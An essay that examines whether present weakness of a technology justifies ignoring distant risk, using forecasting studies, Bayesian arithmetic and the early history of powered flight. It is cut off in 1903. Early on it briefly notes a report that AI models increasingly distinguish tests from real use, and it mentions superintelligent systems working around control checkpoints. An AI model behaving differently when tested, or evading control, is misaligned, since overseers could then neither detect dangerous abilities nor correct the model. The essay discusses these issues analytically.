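# From Present Weakness to Distant Risk: When the Inference Has Held and Failed in the History of Technology

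## The argument and its four premises

New technologies usually begin weak, and people often argue that because a technology cannot yet do serious harm, nobody needs to worry yet about whether it one day could. This is the argument from present weakness. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2021) records the claim that superintelligent machines, meaning machines far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task, are hundreds if not thousands of years away, so any effort spent on their dangers now is wasted. Andrew Ng gave a shorter version of the argument when he compared such worry to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

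The view is common among specialists. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people who work on or study AI whether artificial general intelligence "is too far away to be worth worrying about", and 42% agreed. The survey defined the term as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The figure is rough because only a tenth of the people Field invited replied. The argument can also be made about other technologies. Powered flight, military aircraft, the nuclear chain reaction, the internet, quantum computers and synthetic biology have all had a weak period, and what followed varied considerably.

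People usually say only the first step aloud. In full, the argument has four premises:

1. Today's systems cannot do the dangerous thing.
2. What cannot do it now will not do it for a long time.
3. We shall see it coming, with time to respond.
4. Acting now would be useless or too costly.

Therefore no concern is due now.

Premise 1 is an observation and usually the best supported of the four, but it still needs checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous ability before release. Premise 2 is a forecast, premise 3 adds a guess about how people and institutions will behave, and premise 4 is a judgement of costs. Good evidence for premise 1 is not automatically evidence for the other three.

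### How each premise can fail

Suppose a prison governor worries about drones carrying pistols over the wall. The best hobby drone lifts 700 grams and a pistol weighs 900, so no drone has delivered a pistol or could, and premise 1 is true. But the load that drones can lift has been growing by a tenth each year, and at that rate it will pass 900 grams in the third year. The distance, meaning the time until the technology can do the dangerous thing, is therefore under three years, and premise 2 is false. The governor could estimate this distance from the record of loads, but not from a log of pistol deliveries, which will stay at zero until drones can lift a pistol.

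The load is the limiting quantity here, meaning the measurable property whose value decides whether a technology works. For someone who wants to reach a gutter, the limiting quantity is the length of the ladder. Some limiting quantities have a threshold, a value below which almost nothing happens and above which the effect is large. For example, a heavy wardrobe stays still as someone pushes harder, until it slides. Before then, an observer watching only the wardrobe would think the pushing had achieved nothing.

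Premise 2 can also be true, often because of a bottleneck, a step that still holds a technology back when the other steps have become easy. If drones lift more every year but nobody can steer one past the prison's radio jammer, the growth in load is a poor guide to how far off the risk is. Knowing what a system can do today does not settle whether premise 2 is true of it. For AI, Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically.

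Suppose a central bank knows that no office printer can copy its banknotes, and is right that none will for twenty years. Replacing every note in circulation takes eight years. The manufacturer that eventually makes such a printer develops it in private and starts selling it at once, so the bank learns about it from the first forgeries. Premises 1 and 2 were true, but premise 3 was false, and the bank faces eight years of forged money while it replaces its notes.

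Those eight years are the preparation time, which is how long it takes to put protection in place once work on it begins. A gardener who wants a head-high hedge needs perhaps five years from planting, even if the neighbours have already started building. Let D be the distance, P the preparation time, and W the warning, which is the time between the first sign that people would act on and the danger itself. Premise 3 requires that W ≥ P. Any warning still to come must fit inside the distance, so a short D rules out a long W. But W can be short even when D is long, as in the bank's case, where D = 20, W = 0 and P = 8.

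The computer scientist Stuart Russell centred his 2019 reply to the argument on preparation time. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, he imagines that astronomers detect a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069. Nobody would propose waiting until 2068, because nobody can say in advance how long a defence would take. The example sets both distance and warning at fifty years, so only the preparation time, P, is uncertain. It shows well that distance alone is no reason to wait, but it is a less good analogy for a weak technology, because people disagree about whether the technology poses a danger at all.

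Premise 3 also has a more developed defence, which Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct from articles and interviews as the "Checkpoints for Intervention Argument". Before an AI system could threaten humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it depends on, automate the whole economy, grant it access to weapons and then fail to switch it off, and they could stop at any of these checkpoints. Swoboda and colleagues think the later checkpoints are unpromising, since a superintelligent system could work around them. They find the first checkpoint, the decision whether to build the system, more promising, but it assumes both that people will recognise that they are about to build something dangerous and that they will cooperate to prevent it. As evidence against cooperation, they cite the 2023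 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, which no leading laboratory joined. But a laboratory that thought the danger remote had little reason to pause, so its refusal is weak evidence about what it would do after an unmistakable sign of danger. The two assumptions still need separate support, and people who offer premise 3 often defend only the assumption that the danger will be recognised.

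Premise 4 can fail when the other three hold. For example, a village is laying a new water main. No device on sale can force its valves open from the street, none will for twenty years, and the first one will attract enough attention for the village to change its valves in time. Waiting is safe, but it is still a mistake, because lockable valves cost only ten pounds more apiece while the trench is open. Making the same change later will cost a thousand pounds a valve and require a summer of roadworks. Lock-in is a more extreme case, in which an early design choice has become too expensive to change, as when homeowners want to move a bathroom and find that the drains lie under a concrete floor.

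Defenders of premise 4 tend to stress the uselessness of early safety work more than its cost. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a later survey with the same title as Yampolskiy's, quote the computer scientist Michael Littman, who in 2015 likened designing safety mechanisms for general AI to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. They answer that researchers have already published much safety work. This shows that researchers can do such work, but Littman's point was that the results may not fit the systems that eventually arrive.

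Premise 2 matters mainly as a reason to believe premise 3, because a longer wait gives more chances for a warning sign to appear. If we will have enough warning to prepare (premise 3), waiting is safe however near the danger is. If nothing done now could help, nothing is worth doing now, again regardless of distance. An opponent can therefore accept premises 1 and 2 and still reject the conclusion. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* set off much of the debate about AI, was careful to keep this option open. Dafoe and Russell point out in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that he wrote that his case did not depend on a breakthrough being close.

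### Four claims that resemble the argument

The argument from present weakness rarely appears in print by itself. In September 2026 a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic suggested on American television that humanity might not be here in five years. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disagreed in a post titled *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026). He wrote that machines are not trying to take over and will not be anytime soon, that they are not yet superintelligent but presumably will be, that nobody has shown how a hostile superintelligence would kill everyone, and that the talk of extinction has made the frontier AI companies richer and more powerful. Only his remarks about what machines are and do now, and will do soon, belong to the argument. The rest could be true or false independently of it. Marcus also does not draw the argument's conclusion,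 since he thinks AI already does harm and carries many real risks.

Most of the confusion comes from four neighbouring claims. One is that the technology is impossible. Russell quotes a sentence from AI100, a long-running study of AI at Stanford University, that combines this claim with the claim that the technology is far off: there is "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". A string of failed attempts is at least some evidence about how far off a technology is. Showing that it is impossible takes much more, such as a physical law or a proof, and a person who has one doesn't need to estimate when the technology might arrive.

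Another is that the technology would be harmless even if it were strong. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways humanity might survive AI. Science might stall before AI becomes extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If extremely powerful systems do arrive, people might survive because the systems' goals do not lead them to destroy humanity, or because people can reliably detect and disable the systems whose goals would. AI is no longer weak in the last two cases, so its weakness today has no bearing on them. Its weakness has some bearing on whether science will stall, but only a limited one, because a weak technology can still be improving quickly.

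Another claim is that present harms deserve the attention instead. This is a claim about priorities, and it could be right even if the danger were five years away, provided the present harms were bad enough. Swoboda and colleagues examine one version, that talk of existential risk draws attention away from harms such as misinformation and biased algorithms, and find little evidence for it. In 2024, for instance, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. They accept that some trade-offs are likely. None of this evidence is about when a more capable system will arrive.

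The last is that the danger is real but improbable. In his essay *Don’t worry about superintelligence*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar grants that the threat is above zero but argues that fear of very improbable outcomes should not delay the benefits of AI. Improbable dangers are easy to confuse with distant ones, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster next year is improbable and near, while a disaster in 2150 could be distant and certain. People might buy insurance against the first, but for the second they would ask whether P is shorter than the time left.

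### "No concern" and "no action yet"

Many people who sound as if they accept the conclusion that no concern is due now hold only the weaker view that no action is due yet. A doctor who leaves a small lump alone but books a scan every six months is concerned about it, despite deciding against treatment for now. In the same way, a government could decline to regulate a weak technology while paying someone to track the limiting quantity, estimate the preparation time and decide in advance which signs would lead it to reconsider. Littman took a similar position, objecting to the design of specific mechanisms but not to raising awareness or scoping out possibilities.

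Field's survey suggests that the weaker view is widespread. In it, 42% thought general AI was too far away to be worth worrying about, and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least 19% agreed with both statements. Some of them may have been thinking of catastrophes that don't require general AI. Others may have thought that specialists should worry but that they themselves didn't need to.

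The difference affects whether the argument is consistent, because premise 3 depends on somebody watching. If everyone accepted that no concern is due, nobody would measure the limiting quantity or watch for the first sign, and there would be less warning or none. "No action yet" avoids this problem because it allows people to fund the monitoring that can keep premise 3 true.

### False reassurance and false alarm

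Such a judgement can be wrong in two ways. False reassurance is concluding from weakness that a danger is distant when it is near. False alarm is treating a danger as near when it is distant or never comes. Both errors can do harm. Bengio and colleagues say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" on AI, because acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

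Defenders of the argument cite past false alarms, much as its critics cite false reassurances. The political scientist Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, lists a century of predicted catastrophes that did not happen. They include the forecast, after the First World War, that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, and Hans Morgenthau's statement in 1979 that the world was moving inescapably towards a strategic nuclear war. These examples are a good reason to be wary of confident prophecy. They are less useful as support for the argument from present weakness, because nuclear weapons in 1979 were not weak. Any such list may also include alarms that were justified, because when people take an alarm seriously and no disaster follows, it is hard to tell from the outside whether the alarm was false or the precautions worked.

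A verdict on the argument has to count both false reassurances and false alarms, because anyone can avoid the first by worrying about every new technology, or the second by worrying about none. Suppose twenty technologies are all weak today and three of them become dangerous within ten years. Someone who applies the argument to all twenty is right seventeen times and falsely reassured three times, while someone who worries about all twenty raises seventeen false alarms. If a false reassurance does r times as much harm as a false alarm, applying the argument does less harm than worrying about everything only while r is below 17/3, or about 5.7. If worrying means having a few people keep watch, a false alarm does little harm and r could easily be far higher. If it means banning a useful technology, r may be well under 5. A list of sceptics who were proved wrong covers only the three false reassurances,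 and a list of failed prophecies covers at best some of the seventeen cases where the argument was right.

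## How much present weakness says about distance

Premise 2 treats weakness today as evidence that danger is far off. The strength of that evidence depends on whether we would see the same weakness if the danger were near. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, makes this precise. The new odds that a claim is true are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

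Suppose that, before looking at what a technology can do, we put the chance that it becomes dangerous within ten years at 20%, and then we find that the best system is weak. If progress is gradual, a technology that close to being dangerous would probably show signs of it already, so assume that only 20% of such technologies look weak now, while all the others do. Out of 100 technologies, 20 will become dangerous within ten years, and 4 of those look weak now, as do all of the other 80. So 4 of the 84 weak ones will become dangerous within ten years, and the chance falls from 20% to about 5%.

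Now suppose that progress comes at a threshold, so that a system can look feeble until shortly before it becomes dangerous. The probability that it looks feeble is then, say, 0.9 even if the danger is near. This time 18 of the 20 near technologies look feeble, out of 98 that look feeble in total, so the chance that the danger is near falls only from 20% to about 18%. Both observers started at 20% and saw the same feeble system, so their estimates differ only because they made different assumptions about how progress comes.

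A system's present weakness is evidence that a danger is distant when we know how far the system falls short. The fact that it cannot yet do the dangerous thing would be true whether the danger was two years away or fifty, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it should not change anyone's mind. The prison governor's empty log of pistol deliveries is an example. But if the governor learned that the best drone lifts only 90 grams, a tenth of a pistol's weight, he would have evidence that the danger is further off, because such a large shortfall would be very surprising if the danger were two years away. People who defend premise 2 often cite an inability, but they need a measured shortfall to support it.

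### Why a shortfall gives no date

Even when we can measure how far a system is below a dangerous level, we can't estimate when it will reach that level without knowing its growth rate. A system at one thousandth of the dangerous level would reach it in about 10 years if it doubled every year, since ten doublings multiply it by 1,024. If it grew by 10% a year, it would take about 72 years. In general, if a system must grow by a factor S and grows by a fraction g each year, the distance in years is D = ln S / ln(1 + g).

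Actual rates vary more widely than this. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) estimated how fast the costs of 66 products and technologies had changed. At those rates, a thousandfold fall in cost would take anywhere from eight years to several centuries.

| Technology | Average fall in cost per year | Years for a thousandfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 8 |
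| Transistors | 39% | 14 |
| Solar modules | 10% | 69 |
| Milk (US) | 2% | about 350 |

Fast growth is also easy to misjudge by eye. A system that starts at a thousandth of the dangerous level and doubles yearly is at 3% of that level after five years, 13% after seven and 51% after nine. Someone who checked after five years would think the system had barely started towards that level, although half the time needed to reach it had passed.

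### How well past trends predict

Forecasters usually estimate a technology's rate of improvement from past data. Farmer and Lafond tested how well this works by hindcasting, which means forecasting from only the data available at some past date and comparing the forecast with what happened. They made more than 6,000 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, for 53 technologies with falling costs, and estimated each rate from just five yearly changes.

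Their model is a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost moves by a fixed average amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. In its simplest version, the expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead, based on m past yearly changes, grows in proportion to

τ + τ²/m.

The τ term comes from future shocks, and the τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated average rate. The second term is larger when the forecast horizon is longer than the record. This matters for the argument from present weakness because weak technologies tend to be young and have short records.

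The hindcast errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the model predicted, once Farmer and Lafond allowed shocks to carry over partly from one year to the next. They found no significant bias in either direction at horizons up to 11 years. At longer horizons, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, so extrapolation in this sample did not tend to give false reassurance by underestimating progress.

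They then forecast the price of solar modules, using 33 yearly changes up to 2013, when a watt of capacity cost 82 cents. Their formula gives a central forecast of about 15 cents for 2030. One standard deviation is a factor of 2.8 either way, which equals about ten years of solar's usual progress. A technology with solar's record that needed to improve 5.5-fold would have a central forecast of 17 years to get there and about a one in six chance of getting there within ten.

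The price has since fallen faster than the trend. Modules cost about 9 cents a watt at the end of 2025, according to an industry report quoted by Human Progress, a price the trend line had predicted for around 2035. The outcome was still within the forecast's 95% range, so the forecast's error estimate was more accurate than its central date.

Estimates of distance also depend on what drives the trend. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six formulas on 62 technologies. The best forecasts came from Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. A plain exponential trend over time, a generalised form of Moore's law, was close behind. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) found a similar near-tie and attributed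 it to production usually growing at a fairly steady rate, which makes the two formulas give much the same answer. But if production or research effort is what brings costs down, a war programme or an investment boom could shorten the distance, and a trend over time fitted to quieter years would miss it.

I would not apply these results to technologies that do not work yet. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten consecutive years of cost and production figures, so everything in their sample was already in production. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their 66 technologies because the data showed no clear improvement, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. The hindcasts are good evidence that people can extrapolate the progress of a working technology that is already improving, but not evidence about when a technology that has never worked will start working. *Artificial General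 Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes the more general point that extrapolation assumes continuity, so it cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

Progress can come in bursts even where the long-run trend looks smooth, and in such fields a year of little progress is weak evidence that the next will also bring little. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) tracked the best electronic components on sale, using distributors' catalogues with 1.7 million product records. They counted a year as a substantial advance if the best level of a capability improved by more than about 26%. In the 29 capabilities they studied most closely, 78% of these advances were over within a single year. When they tried to forecast advances across 204 capabilities, adding data on competition and product mix gave no better forecasts than using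 each capability's own history alone.

Experts' forecasts of when a technology will arrive have a mixed record. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) had ten US Army scientists check 81 forecasts from the 1990s about the year 2020, and judged their overall accuracy quite high. They also cite a study by Fye and coworkers in which only 14% of forecasts looking 11 or more years ahead succeeded. Fye and coworkers used a much stricter standard, requiring the event to fall close to the predicted year (within six years of it for a 20-year forecast). Kott and Perconti counted a technology as correctly forecast if it existed by 2020, so one that arrived in 2005 would pass. Their standard is reasonable for planning research budgets, but it cannot detect dangers that arrive sooner than expected, which is the error that matters for false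 reassurance.

### Waiting without memory

Some technologies cannot work until someone discovers a missing fact or method. The simplest model of this wait is rolling a die until it shows a one. The expected wait is six rolls, and it is still six after twenty failures, because earlier rolls don't affect later ones. It is also six just before the roll that succeeds, so someone who correctly estimates "six more rolls" each time gives no warning that success is near.

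Waits of this kind are called memoryless. If a technology behaves like this, an observer one year before the discovery has the same evidence as an observer fifty years before it, so today's failure does not make the danger less likely to be near.

That assumes we know how many sides the die has. Suppose it is equally likely to have six or twenty. The expected wait starts at 13 rolls and rises to about 19 after twenty failures, because a six-sided die would rarely fail for so long. Failed attempts are therefore some evidence of distance, since they suggest that the problem is hard. But only real attempts count as rolls, so years in which nobody tried should be left out.

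Mathematical proofs are perhaps the closest real case. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, collected 144 conjectures, 60 of them settled. They could not reject a memoryless model with a 1% chance of resolution each year, or an average wait of 100 years. Bergal, in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, fitted the same kind of curve to a similar list and got a half-life of 117 years, which implies an average wait of about 170 years. Both relied on conjectures famous enough for Wikipedia, and Hisano and Sornette warn that growth in the number of mathematicians may hide the true pattern. I think the memoryless model is a fair first guess here, but I wouldn't put much weight on the estimated rate.

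Such a model is easy to misapply. Hisano and Sornette gave a 41% chance that someone would settle P versus NP, the most famous open question about the limits of computation, by 2024. That seems to be the chance of a solution within 53 years at 1% a year, counting from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem. But 41 of those years had already passed without a solution. If the yearly chance stays at 1% however long the problem has been open, the forecast should cover only the remaining twelve years, which gives a chance of about 11%.

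The chance per year can change. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AI models solved over half of the research-level problems in the First Proof test. If new tools raise the yearly chance of a proof from 1% to 10%, the chance of one within ten years rises from about 10% to 65%, which nobody could have predicted from the record of earlier failures.

The arrival of new drugs as a group also looks roughly memoryless. *A theoretical examination of the relative importance of evolution management* cites an analysis in which drug company output from 1950 to 2008 fits a constant average rate. A particular drug is different because it has to go through trials that outsiders can follow.

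Technologies resemble the die less when knowledge builds up along the way. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, modelled firms competing to make a discovery. In the simplest form of his model, a firm's chance of success per unit of time is

h = λu + γz,

where u is its current effort, z is the knowledge it has built up from past effort, and λ and γ say how much each of these helps. If γ is zero, only current effort matters and the wait is memoryless. If γ is positive, a growing stock of knowledge raises the chance of success, so the expected wait can shorten while the technology still does nothing. Someone inside the firm might see this happening. An outsider who looks only for a working product would not.

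Sequencing the human genome was even less like a die roll, because the scientists could count how much they had read. But the expected completion date still moved earlier when effort rose. After the company Celera Genomics challenged the public Human Genome Project in 1998, the project moved its target up from 2005 to 2003, and Celera completed a draft in 2000.

### When weakness is strong evidence

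The argument from present weakness is strongest when progress is gradual, public and measured. Suppose the prison governor has twenty years of records showing that drone loads grow by about a tenth each year, that every serious maker publishes its best load, and that the best today is 90 grams. At that rate, a 900-gram load is about 24 years away. If the best load would be this small in only 2% of cases where the danger was within ten years, then a 20% prior chance of danger within ten years falls to about 0.5%, and the governor has good reason to worry less.

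The 24-year estimate depends on each of these conditions. If a new kind of motor could multiply loads tenfold at once, the estimate would be of little use. If one maker were secretly five years ahead, the governor would have 19 years. If nobody weighed the loads, the governor could again only count deliveries. The governor would also have to look at the best drones, not just ordinary ones. In electronics, M'Hamdi and Jeong found that only about 1.5% of products came near the best level available for a typical capability.

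An obvious objection is that nobody knows in advance the growth law, the rule by which the level will rise. The governor's twenty years of steady growth don't rule out a new motor next year. Even a long steady trend may be less uniform than it looks. *The real cost of sequencing* describes the multi-decade trends in computing as many overlapping S-curves, each an innovation that starts slowly, speeds up and levels off. The trend continues only if the next innovation arrives in time.

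I think this objection rules out confident dates, but present weakness is still some evidence that the danger is distant. In the 20% example, if we give equal weight to gradual progress and to a threshold, the probability of seeing weakness when the danger is near is halfway between 0.2 and 0.9, or 0.55. The chance of a near danger then falls to about 12%. To get it below 10%, we would have to be about 65% sure that progress is gradual. So someone who finds present weakness very reassuring needs a reason to expect gradual progress, and the fact that it has been gradual so far is only part of one.

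Such a reason might come from theory, which sometimes reveals a threshold before anyone reaches it, as with the neutron multiplication factor in a nuclear chain reaction. Historical studies of sudden jumps also give a rough idea of how common they are, and past rates help to set a limit on speed. In Farmer and Lafond's list, DNA sequencing had the fastest average improvement, with its cost falling a thousandfold in about eight years. Even at that rate, a technology that falls short by a factor of a million would need about 16 years to close the gap. This limit comes from 66 cases that researchers happened to have data on, so it might well be broken, but a person who expects the danger in five years should be able to explain why this technology would improve so much faster.

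Measuring again also helps. Solar prices typically strayed from their trend by about 15% in a year. With that much noise, one more year of data would usually distinguish yearly doubling from 10% growth, and so a distance of 10 years from one of 72. It would not distinguish 10% growth from 20% growth, which would reduce the distance from 72 years to 38.

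## The limiting quantity: powered flight, 1888 to 1908

The geologist Joseph LeConte and the astronomer Simon Newcomb, two of the best-known American scientists of their day, argued that no machine would carry a person through the air. They gave physical reasons as well as pointing to failed machines, and much of their physics was sound. Their arguments test premise 2 better than a careless remark would, because both men tried to identify the obstacle to flight.

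### LeConte's heaviest birds

In 1888, LeConte argued in *Popular Science Monthly* that a true flying machine was physically impossible. No flying animal weighs much more than fifty pounds, he wrote, although nature has had every opportunity to produce heavier ones. He considered an animal's body a far better engine than any that people could hope to build, so he reasoned that a flying machine could not weigh more than fifty pounds either. But a machine with its fuel and engineer, he wrote, would weigh at least three or four hundred pounds.

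The weak step in LeConte's argument is the comparison between animals and engines. It was fair enough in 1888, when a steam engine with its boiler and water gave little power for its weight. But LeConte treated it as permanent, although engines, unlike muscles, were improving. His limiting quantity was really engine power per unit of weight, and he had no figure for how much flight would need.

Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, soon supplied one. He whirled flat plates on a long rotating arm, measured the forces on them, and reported in 1891 that one horsepower could hold up as much as 200 pounds. LeConte softened his conclusion after these experiments. Langley's figure was for bare plates, and a real machine would also have to push its frame and pilot through the air, but the figure left a lot of room for such losses. The machine that flew in 1903 had to lift only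 62.5 pounds per horsepower, according to Bookworks' *1903 Wright Flyer* (2014).

The Wright brothers drew hope from the same animals. Smithsonian Education's *The Wright Brothers* quotes a 1909 deposition in which Wilbur Wright recalled that people had treated human flight as "the standard of impossibility". He and Orville came to doubt this because animals with very different bodies could fly. That is decent evidence that flight does not require one special kind of body, but it does not answer LeConte's point about weight.

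### Newcomb's doubling argument

Newcomb made a more exact argument in *Is the Airship Coming?*, published in *McClure's Magazine* in September 1901. If two flying machines have the same design but one is twice as large in every dimension, the larger weighs eight times as much, because weight increases with volume. Wing area increases only with the square of the dimensions, so the larger machine has four times as much wing, and each square foot of wing must hold up twice the weight. The builder could make the parts thinner, but they would be weaker.

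Newcomb concluded that the first successful flying machine would be the smallest possible one, built by a watchmaker and carrying "nothing heavier than an insect". A machine that could carry a person, he wrote, would need some new metal or some new force. He saw the same pattern in nature, where insects are the most numerous flyers and the largest is the condor, which is said to have trouble taking off after a large meal.

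Newcomb repeated the argument in *The Independent* in October 1903. *The Prospects for Flying*, a newspaper summary of that article, includes his example of a flyer that fits in a matchbox and can carry one button. He said a version twice as large might carry two or three buttons, but never more than four.

Suppose the first machine in the example is two inches long and weighs a quarter as much as a button, so that its wings hold up 1.25 buttons' weight in all. After one doubling in length, the wings hold up 5 and the machine weighs 2, which leaves 3 for the load. After a second, they hold up 20 and the machine weighs 16, which leaves 4. After a third, when the machine is sixteen inches long, they hold up 80 but the machine weighs 128, so on this reasoning it cannot support even its own weight.

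### What happens when the machine flies faster

Newcomb's arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the large machine flies no faster than the small one. The lift on a wing is

lift = ½ × ρ × v² × A × C,

where ρ is the density of the air, v is the speed, A is the wing area, and C is the lift coefficient, a number that depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the air. In level flight the lift must equal the weight. If doubling the machine multiplies the weight by 8 and A by 4, while ρ and C stay the same, then v² has to double. So the larger machine needs to fly √2 times as fast, or about 1.4 times. The sixteen-inch flyer that fell to the floor would have stayed up if it had flown about a quarter faster.

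The extra speed takes extra power. Two machines of the same shape, flying at the same angle, have roughly the same ratio of lift to drag, so eight times the weight means eight times the drag. Power is drag multiplied by speed, so the larger machine needs about 11.3 times the power (8 × √2), or about 1.4 times as much per pound. In general, a machine k times as large needs √k times the speed and √k times the power per pound. Enlarging a one-inch model to the forty-foot span of the Wrights' first powered machine multiplies both by about 22. If the speed stayed constant, as Newcomb assumed, the wings would produce only 1/480 of the lift needed.

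Newcomb was right that size makes flight harder, but he was wrong to conclude that it made flight impossible. He knew the relevant physics. *The Achievement of Flight*, a chapter of a NASA history of aerodynamics, dates the discovery that air forces grow with the square of speed to the seventeenth century. Newcomb used this law in his *McClure's* article, but only to argue that balloons are too bulky to push through the air quickly without difficulty. By October 1903 he had accepted that speed holds an aeroplane up, and he asked instead how its owner would ever stop.

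Two parts of Newcomb's argument still hold after the correction. First, he thought that doubling an engine's dimensions would multiply its power by more than four but less than eight, while a flying machine with doubled dimensions needs 11.3 times the power. Any given type of engine therefore limits how large a machine can be and still fly. Second, doubling the machine's dimensions doubles the load on each square inch of a wing spar, so strength also limits size. Both limits depend on the engine and the construction, and a designer can shift them by changing either one.

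Newcomb wrote that we might hope to carry a man if we had a metal so light and rigid that a sheet twenty metres square and a millimetre thick was as stiff as a board and weighed no more than a ton. That is about half a pound per square foot. The glider that the Wrights flew a year later had 305 square feet of wing and weighed about 115 pounds, or less than 0.4 pounds per square foot for the whole craft. They achieved this without a new metal, by stretching cloth over wooden ribs and bracing two wings against each other with struts and wire.

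Newcomb was right in his main point about method, that "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible" is not a sound inference about a wonder that people have long sought and never found. The telegraph's success was no reason to expect an aeroplane. But the long run of failures was fairly weak evidence against one, because many of the failed attempts were nothing like the machine that worked. Medieval tower-jumpers' failures with flapping wings were little evidence about an engine and a fixed wing. Newcomb also compared flight to squaring the circle, but mathematicians had proved that impossible, while he had only a scaling argument against flight that held speed constant.

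Newcomb was also less dogmatic than his reputation suggests. Today in Science History's *Simon Newcomb Quotes* warns that no one has found a source for his most famous line, that flight by heavier-than-air machines is "utterly impossible". In October 1903 he thought it quite likely that the twentieth century would find natural forces that would let people fly between continents. He believed this required a new discovery, and that invention alone would not be enough. In a book published in 1906, he still described the case against a practical flying machine made from known materials and forces as complete. After a pilot had flown from St. Louis to New York, Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* (1911) recalled Newcomb's demand for a substance a hundred times as strong as steel, and pointed out that the aircraft was made of metal, wood and canvas.

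### Wilbur Wright's fifty years

In the month Newcomb's article appeared, Wilbur Wright told a meeting of engineers in Chicago that the difficulties of flight fell into three classes: building wings that would hold the machine up, providing the power to drive it, and balancing and steering it in the air. He said the first two already had partial solutions.

Only weeks earlier, Wilbur had been much gloomier. In a speech to the Aéro-Club de France in Paris on 5 November 1908, he confessed that in 1901 he had told Orville "that men would not fly for 50 years". Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions* prints the text, and Renstrom (2003), in the day-by-day chronology *Wilbur & Orville Wright*, confirms that the club gave Wilbur its gold medal at a banquet that evening. The remark is now often quoted in arguments about AI. *Not within a Thousand Years* gives two other versions: Wilbur's own account,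 in which he predicted that flight would come but that it would "not be within our lifetime", and Orville's later memory of him saying a thousand years. All three are recollections. The first two roughly agree, since Wilbur was 34 in 1901 and would have been 84 after fifty years.

The cause was the brothers' 1901 glider, which produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. They had designed it using the best published figures for the lift of curved wings, which came from the German engineer Otto Lilienthal. The glider still beat the existing gliding distance record, but Wilbur considered the experiments a failure, given the time and money they had spent and how far they still had to go.

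The best-informed person in the field had measured a shortfall and still overestimated the remaining time by 48 years. He had no rate of progress from which to estimate how long closing the gap would take. Part of the shortfall was an error in the brothers' calculations of how the glider should perform. Engineers converted speed and area into force with a constant called Smeaton's coefficient, and the usual value was about 50% too high. Lilienthal's tables also did not fit the particular wings the brothers had built. Better data would therefore improve the next glider without any new material or force, and getting the data took about three months.

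### Wings and control

Between October and December 1901 the Wrights tested small model wings in a wind tunnel, a box with a fan at one end. Their instrument balanced the lift on a model wing against the force of the wind on flat plates. Because the same wind produced both forces, the result did not depend on Smeaton's coefficient or on knowing the exact wind speed. Renstrom credits the Wrights with the first tables from which anyone could design an aeroplane that would fly.

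They built their next glider from these tables and made between 700 and 1,000 glides with it in September and October 1902. The longest covered 622.5 feet and lasted 26 seconds. The glider performed as the tables predicted, which the brothers took as a sign that they could now calculate how a machine would behave before building it.

The brothers also learned about control from the glides. They steered by twisting the wings so that one side lifted more than the other. The side with more lift also had more drag, and the fixed fins at the back did not correct for this. In early October they replaced the fins with a movable rudder linked to the wing-twisting mechanism. The pilot could then control the machine in all three directions it could turn.

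Control was the hardest of the three quantities for an outsider to judge. A sceptic could look up the weight of an engine or a table of lift, but had no way to measure how close anyone was to balancing an aircraft. LeConte did not mention control in his argument, nor did Newcomb in his doubling argument.

### The autumn of 1903

Langley had meanwhile acted on his own figures. In 1896 his steam-driven model, with a 14-foot span and a weight of about 25 pounds, flew about 3,000 feet over the Potomac River. He then built a much larger version to carry a pilot, with a petrol engine of about 52 horsepower. Each horsepower had to lift only about 15 pounds, so Langley had roughly four times as much power for the weight as the Wrights would have.

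On 7 October 1903 Langley's crew launched the machine from a houseboat, and it dropped straight into the river. Two days later the *New York Times* ran an editorial titled "Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly". According to Pessimists Archive's *When the Wright Brothers Proved the NYtimes Wrong*, the editorial drew on the theory of evolution to suggest that success might take one to ten million years. The estimate did not take engine power or lift into account. On 8 December he tried again, and the machine broke up as it left the launching track.

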